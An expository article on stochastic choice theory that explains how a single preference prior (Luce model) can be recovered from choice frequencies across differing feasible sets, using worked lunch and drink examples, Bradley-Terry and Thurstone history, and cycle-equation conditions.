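# Recovering a Preference Prior from Choices Made in Different Feasible Sets

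## Choices from changing feasible sets and the idea of a preference prior

Stochastic choice theory, a field shared by economics, psychology and statistics, describes choices by probabilities. Someone offered the same lunch options on many days will usually not pick the same one every day. Researchers use the frequencies of these choices as data and look for a simple description of the preferences that would produce them. This is harder when the options change, for example because the shop runs out of bread or because an experimenter offers only two samples at a time so that the tasters don't tire. The frequencies from different occasions are then no longer directly comparable. The problem has a neat solution if all the choices can be explained by one fixed probability distribution over everything that might be on offer, which is called the preference prior.

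An *alternative* is anything a person might choose, and X is the set of all alternatives. The *feasible set* M, which much of the literature calls a menu or a choice set, is the part of X available on a given occasion. The *choice probability* P(a, M) is the probability that the person chooses a when the feasible set is M, and these probabilities add up to 1 within any one M. The notation comes from Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), who note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that real datasets typically don't contain all the possible feasible sets, or even all the pairs. Full coverage is difficult because the number of sets grows quickly. Four alternatives make 11 sets with at least two members, and ten alternatives make 1,013.

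### A running example

Let the alternatives be apples, bread, cheese and dates, and suppose that someone has chosen 280 times from three different feasible sets.

| Feasible set | Apples | Bread | Cheese | Dates | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {apples, bread, cheese} | 40 | 30 | 20 | – | 90 |
| {cheese, dates} | – | – | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| {apples, dates} | 80 | – | – | 20 | 100 |
| Total choices | 120 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 280 |
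| Times feasible | 190 | 90 | 180 | 190 | |

In {apples, bread, cheese} the person took apples 40 times out of 90, a share of 0.44. (Ninety choices pin down a probability only roughly, but the arithmetic stays cleaner if the observed shares stand in for the probabilities.)

The *odds* of a to b in M are P(a, M) divided by P(b, M). In the three-member set, the odds of apples to cheese are 40/20, or 2. The number of choices cancels, and so does the share that went to bread. The odds of cheese to dates in {cheese, dates} are also 2, and the odds of apples to dates in {apples, dates} are 4. The *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, are often easier to work with. Odds of 2 become 0.69, odds of 1/2 become −0.69, and even odds become 0. Multiplying odds is then the same as adding log-odds.

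An *odds ratio* is the odds between two alternatives in one feasible set divided by the odds between the same two in another. No pair in the table appears in two sets, so suppose the person also chose from {apples, cheese} and took apples 60 times and cheese 20. The odds of apples to cheese would be 3 without bread and 2 with it, giving an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the presence of bread made no difference to those odds.

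A fair comparison of the items has to account for both how often each was feasible and what else was available. By total choices, apples come first with 120, followed by cheese with 80, dates with 50, and bread with 30. But bread was feasible on only 90 occasions, and in the one set that included both bread and cheese, the person chose bread more often, 30 times to 20. Dividing each total by the number of times the item was feasible still puts cheese (44%) ahead of bread (33%), because dates were the only alternative on half of the occasions when cheese was feasible, while apples were available every time bread was.

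The same distortion appears in real data. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reworks a taste test of four variants of one product, which Otto Dykstra had reported in 1960. The tasters compared two variants at a time, some pairs far more often than others: there were 140 comparisons of variant 1 with variant 2, only 54 of 1 with 3, and none of 3 with 4. Variant 1 was chosen 66 times, more than variant 3 (56) or variant 4 (45), so it ranks second by a simple count. But it appeared in 251 comparisons, against 117 and 115 for those two, and in direct comparison it lost to variant 3 by 15 to 39 and to variant 4 by 23 to 34. Bradley fitted weights that account for which variants each one was compared with. Variant 1 had the lowest weight, 0.11, compared with 0.14 for variant 4, 0.23 for variant 3 and 0.52 for variant 2.

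### The preference prior

A *preference prior* is a probability distribution p over all of X which, conditioned on a feasible set, gives the choice probabilities in that set. In symbols,

P(a, M) = p(a) / Σ p(b), where the sum runs over every b in M.

In another example with drinks, suppose p is 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for water. These are the choice probabilities when all three are feasible. If the tea runs out, coffee and water have a total of 0.5, and dividing by that total gives 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for water. The odds of coffee to water are 1.5 in both cases. Keeping these odds constant is a substantive assumption about the chooser, which Duncan Luce made an axiom in 1959. A chooser whose odds change when the tea runs out has no preference prior in this sense.

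Computing a choice probability from a known prior therefore takes one division. The inverse problem is to determine, from the lunch data alone, whether a single distribution over apples, bread, cheese and dates yields 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 in the first set, 2/3 and 1/3 in the second, and 4/5 and 1/5 in the third, and whether that distribution is unique. A unique distribution would also determine quantities that nobody observed, such as the odds of bread to dates, which were never offered together, or the choice probabilities if all four foods were offered.

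A preference prior is easy to confuse with a ranking, but it records the odds of choosing one item over another as well as their order. The person in the example takes apples more often than bread and bread more often than cheese. That order would be the same if the counts had been 87, 2 and 1, but the odds of apples to bread would be 43.5 instead of 1.33. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, accepts the usual objection that ranks obscure the magnitude of differences when judges can give quantitative answers. A single choice shows only that one item was chosen over the others available, so estimating the magnitudes requires repeated choices.

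A preference prior is a utility function of the kind used by Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, who give each alternative a positive utility v and let the chooser take it with probability equal to its share of the total utility in the feasible set. The choice probabilities don't determine the scale of v. Utilities of 5, 3 and 2 for tea, coffee and water give the same probabilities as 50, 30 and 20. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give a short proof that v is unique up to a common factor when choice probabilities exist for every feasible set. Econometricians mostly work with the logarithm of v, where the common factor becomes an added constant and the zero point is arbitrary. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes the scale, and each weight is then the share of choices that the alternative would get if all of X were feasible.

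The word "prior" suggests belief, and the mathematics is the same. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025) explain the correspondence in *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"*. If X is a set of possible states of the world and each feasible set is a piece of information that narrows them down, the weights become a prior belief whose conditional probabilities match a given collection of posteriors. Economists know the search for such a belief as the common prior problem, from John Harsanyi's work on games in the late 1960s. The interpretation is different, though. Learning that the state is c or d rules out the other states, whereas finding only cheese and dates on the table leaves a person with fewer things to eat, and there is no fact about which of the two is "true".

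Statisticians also use "prior" to mean a distribution that describes an analyst's uncertainty about unknown quantities before seeing the data. *Prior distributions for random choice structures* (McCausland and Marley, 2013) constructs such priors over choice probabilities. For example, an analyst who does not know whether the chooser's weight on tea is 0.3 or 0.5 might give each value a probability of one half, then revise those probabilities after observing choices. The weights 0.3 and 0.5 come from two candidate preference priors, while the probabilities of one half describe the analyst's uncertainty about which candidate is correct.

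### One chooser or many

The counts so far have come from one person, but they could also come from a canteen's record of 280 customers who chose once each. The formulas are the same in both cases, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm allow for both by writing "decision maker(s)", but the interpretation differs. If a single person has odds of 2 for cheese over dates, that person wavers and takes cheese two times in three. In a population, the same odds mean that two customers in three take cheese, and perhaps none of them ever wavers.

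Thurstone (1927) already made this distinction in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, where he set out his method first for a single observer who compares each pair of items repeatedly. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he wrote that the observer would ideally judge each pair several hundred times. He then extended the method to a group in which each member judges each pair once. He thought this extension was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting, and he made an exception for groups "split in some curious way" by their prejudices.

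A small example from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 paper, reproduced in Bradley's 1982 chapter, shows a split of that kind. Two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The fitted weights for the three diets are 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47 for the first judge, and 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17 for the second. Fitting the pooled data gives 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which summarizes the combined choices reasonably well but describes neither judge's taste well. Each judge made only fifteen comparisons, but Bradley's test for disagreement between them gives a value that chance alone would reach only about once in sixty tries.

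The population reading also requires the 90 customers who faced {cheese, dates} to resemble the 100 who faced {apples, dates}, a condition with no counterpart for one steady chooser. If the canteen served dates with cheese on weekdays and with apples at weekends, a difference in choices between the two sets might be due entirely to differences between weekday and weekend customers.

### What the early work set out to measure

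Thurstone, a psychologist at Chicago, wanted to measure qualities for which there is no physical instrument, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen or a child's drawing, or the position of an opinion on a disputed public issue. He started by noting that an observer who compares the same two specimens twice may answer differently. He supposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. The distance between two specimens then follows from how often observers put one above the other. In his simplest case, the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large for every specimen, and a specimen that wins three-quarters of its comparisons with another lies about 0.95 units above it, where a unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. The origin of the scale is arbitrary.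 In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" and wrote that the law's main characteristic was that it needed no physical measurement.

The formula with weights came from chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, wanted to rate players fairly in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others, so that counting wins has the same defect as counting lunches. He gave each player a positive strength u, set the probability that player r beats player s at u_r / (u_r + u_s), and looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. These strengths measure skill, since nobody is choosing anything. Because their scale is arbitrary, Zermelo made them add up to 1, or to 100 in his worked example, the New York masters' tournament of 1924, as Glickman recounts in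 *Introductory note to 1928*. (The note's title reflects uncertainty about whether Zermelo's paper dates from 1928 or 1929.) Hardly anyone took up the work, and by Glickman's account the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years.

Bradley and Terry arrived at Zermelo's formula independently in 1952 while working on food testing. In his 1953 article, Bradley argues against asking tasters for scores because the scales are arbitrary, some tasters use only part of the range, and the difference between two samples can shrink when a better third one is added. Asking which of two samples is better avoids the scale and is easier on the palate. Bradley and Terry's model assigns each treatment (each diet, in the pork test) a "true rating". Bradley notes that the model amounts to Thurstone's with a slightly different bell curve in place of the normal one, and Hamilton and colleagues report that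 the two usually fit data about equally well. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) lists worth, skill and merit parameters among the later names for the ratings. Bradley's 1982 description of them as "relative selection probabilities" comes closest to the idea of a preference prior.

All of this concerned pairs, but Luce's *Individual choice behavior* (1959) dealt with feasible sets of any size. Luce wanted a general law of choice that would apply to perception, utility and learning. His axiom ties the choice probabilities in a small feasible set to those in any larger set that contains it. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) records Luce's observation that the axiom requires the choice probabilities in different feasible sets to be related as conditional probabilities are.

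## When choosing amounts to conditioning on what is feasible

Let A be a feasible set and B a smaller set inside it, and let P(B, A) be the probability that someone facing A chooses something in B, which is the sum of P(b, A) over every b in B. Luce's choice axiom is that, for every a in B,

P(a, A) = P(a, B) P(B, A).

The person chooses as if they first settled on B, a subset of A, and then picked from B as they would if nothing else were on offer. In the drinks example, coffee has probability 0.6 once the tea has run out. Multiplying this by 0.5, the probability of choosing coffee or water from the full set, gives coffee's original probability of 0.3.

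The lunch counts don't fit the axiom if they include the 80 extra choices from {apples, cheese}, where the person took apples three times in four. In {apples, bread, cheese}, the person chose apples or cheese on 60 of 90 occasions, or 2/3. Under the axiom, the share of apples in that set would be 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, but it was 4/9.

### Three forms of one assumption

Suppose every feasible alternative has a positive probability of being chosen (positivity), and an observer knows the choice probabilities in every feasible set. Then the choice axiom is equivalent to constant odds, meaning that the odds of choosing a over b are the same in every feasible set that contains both. It is also equivalent to the Luce model, in which each alternative's choice probability is proportional to its positive weight v.

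Start from the choice axiom. Write it once for a and once for b, both in B, and divide one equation by the other. The factor P(B, A) cancels, which leaves

P(a, A) / P(b, A) = P(a, B) / P(b, B).

If B is the pair {a, b}, this equates the odds in A with the odds in the pair. Since A could be any set containing a and b, the odds are the same in every such set.

Now assume constant odds, and let v(x) be P(x, X), the probability of x when everything is feasible. In any feasible set M the odds of b to a are v(b)/v(a), so P(b, M) = P(a, M) v(b)/v(a). Summing over every b in M gives 1 on the left-hand side, and solving for P(a, M) gives

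P(a, M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum runs over every b in M.

This is the Luce model. The weights already sum to 1, so v is the preference prior.

To recover the axiom, let V(M) be the total weight in M. Then v(a)/V(A) is the product of v(a)/V(B) and V(B)/V(A), which in the Luce model are P(a, B) and P(B, A).

Deriving the weights from constant odds uses choices from X itself. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the classical characterizations require choices from either all the feasible sets or, in a version for pairs, all the pairs.

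### Conditional probability

The probability of one event given another is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. So if a single choice from A falls in B, the probability that it is a equals P(a, A) / P(B, A). Under the choice axiom, this is also P(a, B), the probability of choosing a when only the options in B are available.

These two quantities describe different occasions. From choices made when tea was available, we can calculate that 60% of the choices other than tea went to coffee. Whether the same person chooses coffee 60% of the time when tea is unavailable depends on their behaviour and can't be deduced from the rules of probability. The axiom is the assumption that the two percentages are equal.

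Luce's comparison with conditional probabilities has an exact form in Alfréd Rényi's 1955 theory of probability. The usual theory derives conditional probabilities from one unconditional distribution, whereas Rényi starts with a separate distribution for each conditioning event and relates them through a conditioning axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write this axiom for choices as P(a, B) = P(a, A) / P(B, A). They also prove that the choice axiom extends from single alternatives to groups, so that P(C, A) = P(C, B) P(B, A) if C lies inside B and B inside A. Rényi's condition and Luce's axiom coincide under positivity, meaning that no alternative has probability zero.

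When X is finite and positivity holds, the preference prior generates the whole system.

### Processes that lead to constant odds

The simplest process takes the idea of conditioning literally. The person draws an alternative at random from the preference prior p. If the alternative is feasible, they take it, and if not, they draw again from the same p, as often as necessary. Write p(M) for the total prior probability of the feasible set. The person gets a on the first draw with probability p(a), on the second with probability (1 − p(M)) p(a), because the first draw has to fail, and so on. The total is

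p(a) [1 + (1 − p(M)) + (1 − p(M))² + …] = p(a) / p(M),

by the formula for a geometric series, and this is exactly the conditional probability of a given M. With the tea gone, half of the draws fail. Coffee then collects 0.3 on the first draw, 0.15 on the second, 0.075 on the third, and 0.6 in all.

Choosing amounts to conditioning here because a failed draw does not affect the next one. If a person who drew tea and found none always settled for coffee, the nearest substitute, coffee would have probability 0.8 and water 0.2, and the odds of coffee to water would rise from 1.5 to 4. The odds stay constant only if people who draw tea and find none divide between coffee and water in the same proportion as everyone else.

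The same formula also describes choice shares in a population where each customer has a fixed ranking. Suppose that before entering the canteen, each customer draws from p until every alternative has come up at least once, then ranks the alternatives by first appearance. The customer always takes the highest-ranked item on offer. That item is the feasible one that came up first in the draws, so the share of customers who choose a from M is again p(a)/p(M).

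Economists more often start from utility. Suppose each alternative a has a fixed utility u(a), a random disturbance ε(a) is added to it on each occasion, and the person chooses the alternative with the highest total. This is Thurstone's model, except that it does not specify the distribution of the noise. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, with P(ε(a) < x) = exp(−e^(−x)), the choice probabilities are those of the Luce model with v(a) = e^(u(a)).

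To derive this, write each disturbance as ε(a) = −log Y(a), where Y(a) is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, so that −log Y(a) has the Gumbel distribution. The total for a is then log v(a) − log Y(a) = log [v(a)/Y(a)], which is largest exactly when Y(a)/v(a) is smallest. It is as if each feasible alternative a had an alarm clock that rings at random at rate v(a), and the person took the alternative whose clock rings first. The probability density for clock a ringing at time y is v(a) e^(−v(a)y), and each other clock b is still silent at that time with probability e^(−v(b)y). The product of these terms is v(a) e^(−V(M)y), and integrating over y gives v(a)/V(M). Removing a clock can change which one rings first, but it does not change the relative rates of the clocks that remain.

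Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley. Luce had asked in 1959 what kind of noise would turn Thurstone's theory into the choice axiom. Economists know the model mainly from McFadden (1972), who developed it for econometrics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. Yellott proves that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise agree with the choice axiom when people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. With pairs alone, other distributions also agree with it.

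He also offers a reason for the Gumbel's special position. Imagine that someone can have a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and that the host then puts out k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of coffee should stay the same, and Yellott shows that within this family of models only Gumbel noise guarantees it. The best of k independent Gumbel disturbances is again a Gumbel disturbance, shifted up by log k, and the shift is the same for all three drinks. With normal noise the best of k disturbances varies less and less as k grows, so the favourite drink would gain. (If the host put out extra cups of coffee only, the axiom would raise coffee's total share, which is much harder to believe.)

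*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* describes a third process, based on eye-tracking studies of people choosing among several items. The person holds one item in mind, considers another, compares the two with some error, keeps the winner, and repeats this until time runs out. Suppose that a beats b with probability v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), and that the person is as likely to consider a while holding b as to consider b while holding a. If the probability of holding each item is proportional to its weight, switches from b to a are as frequent as switches from a to b, so the probabilities don't change. After many comparisons, the probabilities approach these values from any starting point. Someone with a few seconds in front of a vending machine makes only a few comparisons, so their choices fit the Luce model only approximately.

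Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish these processes, but response times might. A person who redraws needs 1/p(M) draws on average, which is two when the tea is gone and ten when the remaining items have a total prior probability of 0.1. If each draw takes time, they should choose more slowly when the popular items are missing.

### What the weights mix together

Even a perfectly estimated preference prior may describe something other than what the person likes. A customer might take coffee because it tastes good or because it stands at the front of the counter. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* studies this with a *softmax* model, in which a person who has time t to decide chooses a from M with probability proportional to

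exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)).

Here u(a) is the value of a to the person, which they discover only imperfectly in the time available. The *bias* α(a) stands for whatever pulls them towards a before they think about it, such as memory or a prominent position. The noise λ(t) depends on the time allowed. For any fixed t this is a Luce model, so constant odds hold perfectly. The log-odds of a to b are

[α(a) − α(b)] + [u(a) − u(b)] / λ(t).

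Choices at one deadline determine only the sum of the bias and utility terms. Log-odds of 0.69 could come from bias alone, utility alone, or a utility term of 1.39 combined with a bias of −0.69. Adding more feasible sets doesn't help, because the same sum appears in all of them. Choices at one deadline also can't separate u from λ, because doubling both the noise and every utility difference doesn't change the choices.

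Varying the deadline does help. The paper illustrates this with four QR codes, which contain 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares and pay a euro per square. With no time to look, the person picks whichever code catches the eye, so the choices contain only bias. With unlimited time, they count the squares and take the code with 248, and the choices then reveal only the ranking. They would be the same if the next-best code had 10 squares instead of 242. Between these extremes the person makes mistakes, and mistakes are rarer when the difference in value is large, so their frequency carries information about the size of the difference. (Counting is harder than it sounds. Three research assistants with ten minutes each came back with three different sets of counts.)

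To remove the bias, subtract the log-odds at time zero from the log-odds at time t. The paper calls the result the *weight of evidence*. In the softmax model it equals [u(a) − u(b)]/λ(t), with no α in it. An invented example with drinks shows how the calculation works:

| Time allowed | Odds of tea to water | Odds of coffee to water | Odds of tea to coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
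| 10 seconds | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 30 seconds | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 64 | 32 | 2 |

This person prefers tea, but needs more than half a minute for that preference to outweigh an initial bias towards coffee. An observer who saw only the choices at 10 seconds would find a preference prior of 8/13 for coffee, 4/13 for tea and 1/13 for water, and might conclude that coffee is the favourite. Between zero and 10 seconds, however, the odds of tea to water grew by a factor of 4, while those of coffee to water only doubled. The weights of evidence are the logarithms of these factors, 1.39 for tea and 0.69 for coffee, so if water has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, coffee has utility 0.5. Coffee's bias is log 4, its log odds against water at time zero, and tea has no bias. In these units, the noise is 1/1.39, or 0.72, at 10 seconds, and falls to 0.36 at 30 seconds and 0.24 at 60.

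The utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Only the zero is arbitrary for the biases, and fixing the unit of utility also determines the noise.

The method assumes that utilities are the same at every deadline, which the choice data can contradict. In the example, the weight of evidence for tea over water is twice that for coffee over water at every deadline. If the evidence were stronger for tea at 10 seconds but stronger for coffee at 60, no fixed utilities could explain the choices. The paper proves that, for alternatives that vary continuously, the softmax model holds exactly when choices follow a continuous Luce model at each deadline and such comparisons of evidence never reverse as the time allowed grows.

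In practice, nobody can observe a choice made in no time. Choices under two positive deadlines are still enough to recover the utilities up to scale, because the bias α cancels when we take the difference between the deadlines. Recovering the bias itself requires either choices at time zero or independent knowledge of the noise. More time also may not reduce the noise. The paper cites psychological evidence that slack deadlines lead to procrastination, distraction and fatigue.

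### Norm or regularity

By 1977, Luce thought the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps its role "as a canon of probabilistic rationality", as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote him. He regarded it as the probabilistic version of Kenneth Arrow's principle for choice without randomness, which economists know as a form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this principle, a person who picks salmon from a long menu should also pick it from any shorter menu that includes it, because the dishes removed were ones they didn't want. Others doubted the connection, and one critic wrote in 1973 that Luce's condition belonged to an entirely different category because it was about probabilities.

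Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that choice probabilities satisfy the choice axiom exactly when two conditions hold. First, the alternatives that a person sometimes chooses from each feasible set must obey the weak axiom, so that they are the best ones in that set by some fixed ranking. Second, the choice among these best alternatives must follow Rényi's conditioning rule. They present this result as formal support for Luce's claim.

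The support is weaker under positivity, where a preference prior needs it most. The person then chooses each feasible alternative some of the time, so all of them count as best and the weak axiom holds automatically. The argument therefore rests entirely on the conditioning rule, which in this theorem governs how a person breaks ties between equally good options. It is hard to see why rationality should constrain tie-breaking. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee loses nothing by choosing tea over coffee more often when water is also available.

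A second objection is that a sensible person may have good reason to respond to the feasible set. Luce himself described such a case with Howard Raiffa in 1957, and Srivastava and Schrater retell it in *Rational inference of relative preferences*. A diner offered salmon or steak chooses salmon. Then the waiter mentions that there are also frog legs, and the diner switches to steak. The diner doesn't want frog legs but takes them as a sign of a good cook. The shorter menu had suggested a poor cook, who might burn a steak.

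In Srivastava and Schrater's example, the diner's past experience gives salmon a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in upscale ones. If q is the probability that this restaurant is cheap, the expected desirability of salmon is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) and that of steak is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), so steak is better whenever q is below one half. Their diner chooses the better dish. A diner who instead chose in proportion to these values would have odds of 2.33 for salmon over steak when sure that the restaurant is cheap. If seeing a dish they had no wish to eat lowered q to 0.2, those odds would fall to 0.61, an odds ratio of 3.8.

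Srivastava and Schrater conclude that no fixed utilities for the items can account for the switch. That is true if "steak" names one alternative, but a defender of the axiom can reply that steak from a good kitchen and steak from a bad one are different alternatives, and that the diner's odds between properly described dishes never changed. Redescribing the dishes this way increases the number of alternatives and reduces the overlap between feasible sets, because the two steaks are never on the same menu. Without some limit on redescription, a defender could also explain away any change in odds. The axiom is safer where the feasible set gives no information about the items in it, for instance when an experimenter picks the sets at random and tells the participants so. A shop's shelves do give such information, because what the shop stocks usually depends on what is good or what other people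 buy.

Constant odds make choices much simpler to describe. For ten alternatives, a complete description of someone's choices needs 4,097 separate probabilities across the 1,013 feasible sets, while the Luce model needs nine parameters. Much of the early evidence could not settle whether real choices are this simple. Yellott mentions a large body of pair comparisons that the choice axiom fits very well, but Thurstone's normal model and a threshold model that Dawkins proposed in 1969 fit them too, because all three make nearly identical predictions for pairs. An experiment that offers only pairs also never presents the same two alternatives in more than one feasible set, so it cannot show whether adding a third would change the odds between them.

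## Chaining odds to recover the whole prior

If the odds between two alternatives don't depend on what else is on offer, choices from each feasible set reveal the relative weights of its members. An observer can then link sets that share a member to compare alternatives that the person never faced together. Surveyors similarly find the height difference between two distant hills by adding the differences between points along the way.

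### The procedure on the lunch data

Take the shares in the lunch table as exact probabilities again.

1. Compute the odds in each feasible set. In {apples, bread, cheese} they are 4/3 for apples to bread, 3/2 for bread to cheese and 2 for apples to cheese. The other two sets give 2 for cheese to dates and 4 for apples to dates.
2. Draw the *comparison graph*. Its points are the alternatives, and a link joins two of them if they have been feasible together and the person sometimes chose each of them there. The lunch data supply five of the six possible links. Only bread and dates have no link.
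3. Give one alternative a weight of 1. It doesn't matter which, because this only sets the scale. Here it is dates.
4. For every other alternative, find a *chain* to the fixed one, meaning a sequence in which each neighbouring pair has a link, and multiply the odds along it. Cheese has a direct link to dates and gets 2. Bread reaches dates through cheese and gets 3/2 × 2 = 3. Apples get 4 from their direct link.
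5. Divide each weight by the total. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 add up to 10, so the preference prior is 0.4 for apples, 0.3 for bread, 0.2 for cheese and 0.1 for dates.

Conditioning this prior on each of the three feasible sets reproduces all the observed shares, such as 4/9 for apples in the first set. The prior also predicts choices from unobserved sets. The person would take bread over dates three times in four, and would take apples 40% of the time if all four foods were available. The prior gives bread more weight than cheese, although the person took cheese on a larger share of the occasions when it was feasible.

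Multiplying works because the middle alternative cancels. The odds of bread to cheese are v(bread)/v(cheese), the odds of cheese to dates are v(cheese)/v(dates), and their product is v(bread)/v(dates). In log-odds, this is the sum 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10. Repeating this step for every pair produces the *transitive closure* of the observed odds, which gives every pair of alternatives connected by a chain the product of the odds along that chain. For the lunch data, the closure contains the five observed odds and one new entry, odds of 3 for bread to dates.

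Step 4 does not specify which chain to use, because different chains give the same weights here. Linking apples to dates through cheese gives apples a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, the same as the direct link. Linking bread to dates through apples gives bread a weight of 3/4 × 4 = 3. The 80 extra choices from {apples, cheese} would change this. The odds of apples to cheese were 3 in that set, so a chain that uses it gives apples a weight of 3 × 2 = 6, and no single weight for apples fits all the data.

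### When every chain gives the same answer

Consider a *cycle*, a chain that returns to its starting point. It runs through alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and back to a₁, and each step takes place in some feasible set: M₁ for the step from a₁ to a₂, M₂ for the next, and so on. The person must sometimes choose both alternatives in the set used for each step. The *cycle equation* is the requirement that the odds multiply to 1:

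[P(a₁, M₁) / P(a₂, M₁)] × [P(a₂, M₂) / P(a₃, M₂)] × … × [P(aₙ, Mₙ) / P(a₁, Mₙ)] = 1.

In the surveyor's terms, someone who walks in a loop must come back to the height at which they started.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that, for any collection of feasible sets, a Luce model exists exactly when the cycle equation holds around every cycle. They call this condition the General Product Rule and write it without fractions, so that the product of the numerators equals the product of the denominators.

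That version means that circular choices are equally likely in either direction. Suppose the person chooses once from each of the three lunch sets. With probability 4/9 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 8/135, they take apples from the first, cheese from {cheese, dates} and dates from {apples, dates}. These choices form a circle because the person picks apples over cheese, cheese over dates, and dates over apples. The opposite circle, in which they take cheese, then dates, then apples, has probability 2/9 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 8/135. A person with a preference prior therefore does make intransitive choices, about 6% of the time for each of these circles.

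In one half of the proof, we assume the choices follow a Luce model. Each fraction in the cycle equation then equals v(aᵢ)/v(aᵢ₊₁). Every weight appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product is 1.

For the other half, assume that every cycle equation holds, and suppose first that chains connect all the alternatives. Fix some alternative z and set v(z) = 1. For any other alternative a, choose a chain from a to z and let v(a) be the product of the odds along it, as in step 4. The value of v(a) does not depend on which chain we choose. To see this, take two chains from a to z, with products r and s. Following the first chain from a to z and the second back to a makes a cycle. Going backward along the second chain inverts its odds, so the product around the cycle is r × 1/s. This equals 1 by assumption, so r = s.

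It remains to check that these weights reproduce the choice probabilities. Let a and b be two members of a feasible set M, both of which the person sometimes chooses there. One chain from b to z starts with a step to a inside M and then follows a's own chain. Since every chain gives the same answer,

v(b) = v(a) × P(b, M) / P(a, M).

Summing this over all the alternatives b that the person sometimes chooses from M gives a total weight of v(a)/P(a, M), because their choice probabilities sum to 1. P(a, M) is therefore v(a) divided by the total weight, which is the Luce model.

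The comparison graph may split into several *components*, groups of alternatives that chains link to each other but not to any alternative outside the group. The same argument then works within each component, but it doesn't determine the scale of one component relative to another.

The proof does not use positivity. If the person never chooses a particular alternative from a feasible set, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm leave it out of that set's total, and the weights describe how choices divide among the rest. These weights are not quite a preference prior, because a prior would give every alternative with a positive weight some chance of being chosen wherever it is feasible. The difference may be slight in practice. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues quote McFadden's 1973 remark that data cannot distinguish a probability of zero from an extremely small one.

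Ahumada and Ülkü (2018) and Echenique and Saito (2019) had earlier proved the theorem for data that cover every feasible set. Echenique and Saito's name for the condition, cyclical independence, is also in use. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, who reached the general version independently of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, derive it from the earlier one by supposing that the person always chooses one particular alternative from each unobserved set. Only that alternative has positive probability in the set, so the set adds no links and no cycles, and the theorem for complete data applies to incomplete data as well.

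### Where the older conditions are silent

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show what the cycle condition adds using four alternatives and the feasible sets {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. This is the lunch example with {bread, dates} added. Luce's choice axiom can't be tested on these sets, because it compares choices from a set with choices from a smaller set inside it, and none of the four contains another. Constant odds can't be tested either, because no two foods appear together in more than one set.

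Luce also had a condition for data on pairs, now known as the *product rule*. For any three alternatives a, b and c, with each pair offered on its own, the odds of a to b times the odds of b to c must equal the odds of a to c. This is the cycle equation for a triangle of pairs. All three pairs in the example include dates, so they form a star rather than a triangle, and the product rule can't be tested on them.

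The data can still contradict the Luce model. Suppose the person takes bread over dates nine times in ten. The odds of bread to dates are then 9, while those of apples to dates are 4, so bread should have more than twice the weight of apples. But in {apples, bread, cheese}, the person took apples more often than bread. The odds of apples to bread, bread to dates, and dates to apples multiply to 4/3 × 9 × 1/4 = 3. They would multiply to 1, as the Luce model requires, only if the person took bread over dates three times in four, as the recovered prior predicts.

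Even the original three lunch sets can produce a contradiction. If the person had taken apples from {apples, dates} 60 times in 100 instead of 80, the odds of apples to dates would have been 1.5, although the chain through cheese makes them 4. No preference prior would fit, yet no observed pair would have changed its odds between one set and another. Constant odds is equivalent to the existence of a prior when an observer knows the choice probabilities in every feasible set. With fewer sets, part of the assumption concerns odds that nobody has observed, and the cycle equations bring out its consequences for the odds that somebody has. (Real frequencies would rarely satisfy an equation exactly, even for a chooser who has a prior, because chance disturbs them.)

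### How many equations there are to check

A modest dataset can contain many cycles, but most of their equations are redundant. A cycle that stays inside one feasible set satisfies its equation automatically. In the first lunch set, for example, the odds from apples to bread to cheese and back multiply to 4/3 × 3/2 × 1/2 = 1. A cycle that passes through the same alternative twice splits there into two shorter cycles, and its equation follows from theirs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm therefore check only what they call *elementary* cycles, which use more than one set and visit no alternative twice.

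That still leaves redundant equations. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that, under positivity, the number of equations an observer needs is

(sum of the set sizes) − (number of sets) − (number of alternatives) + (number of components).

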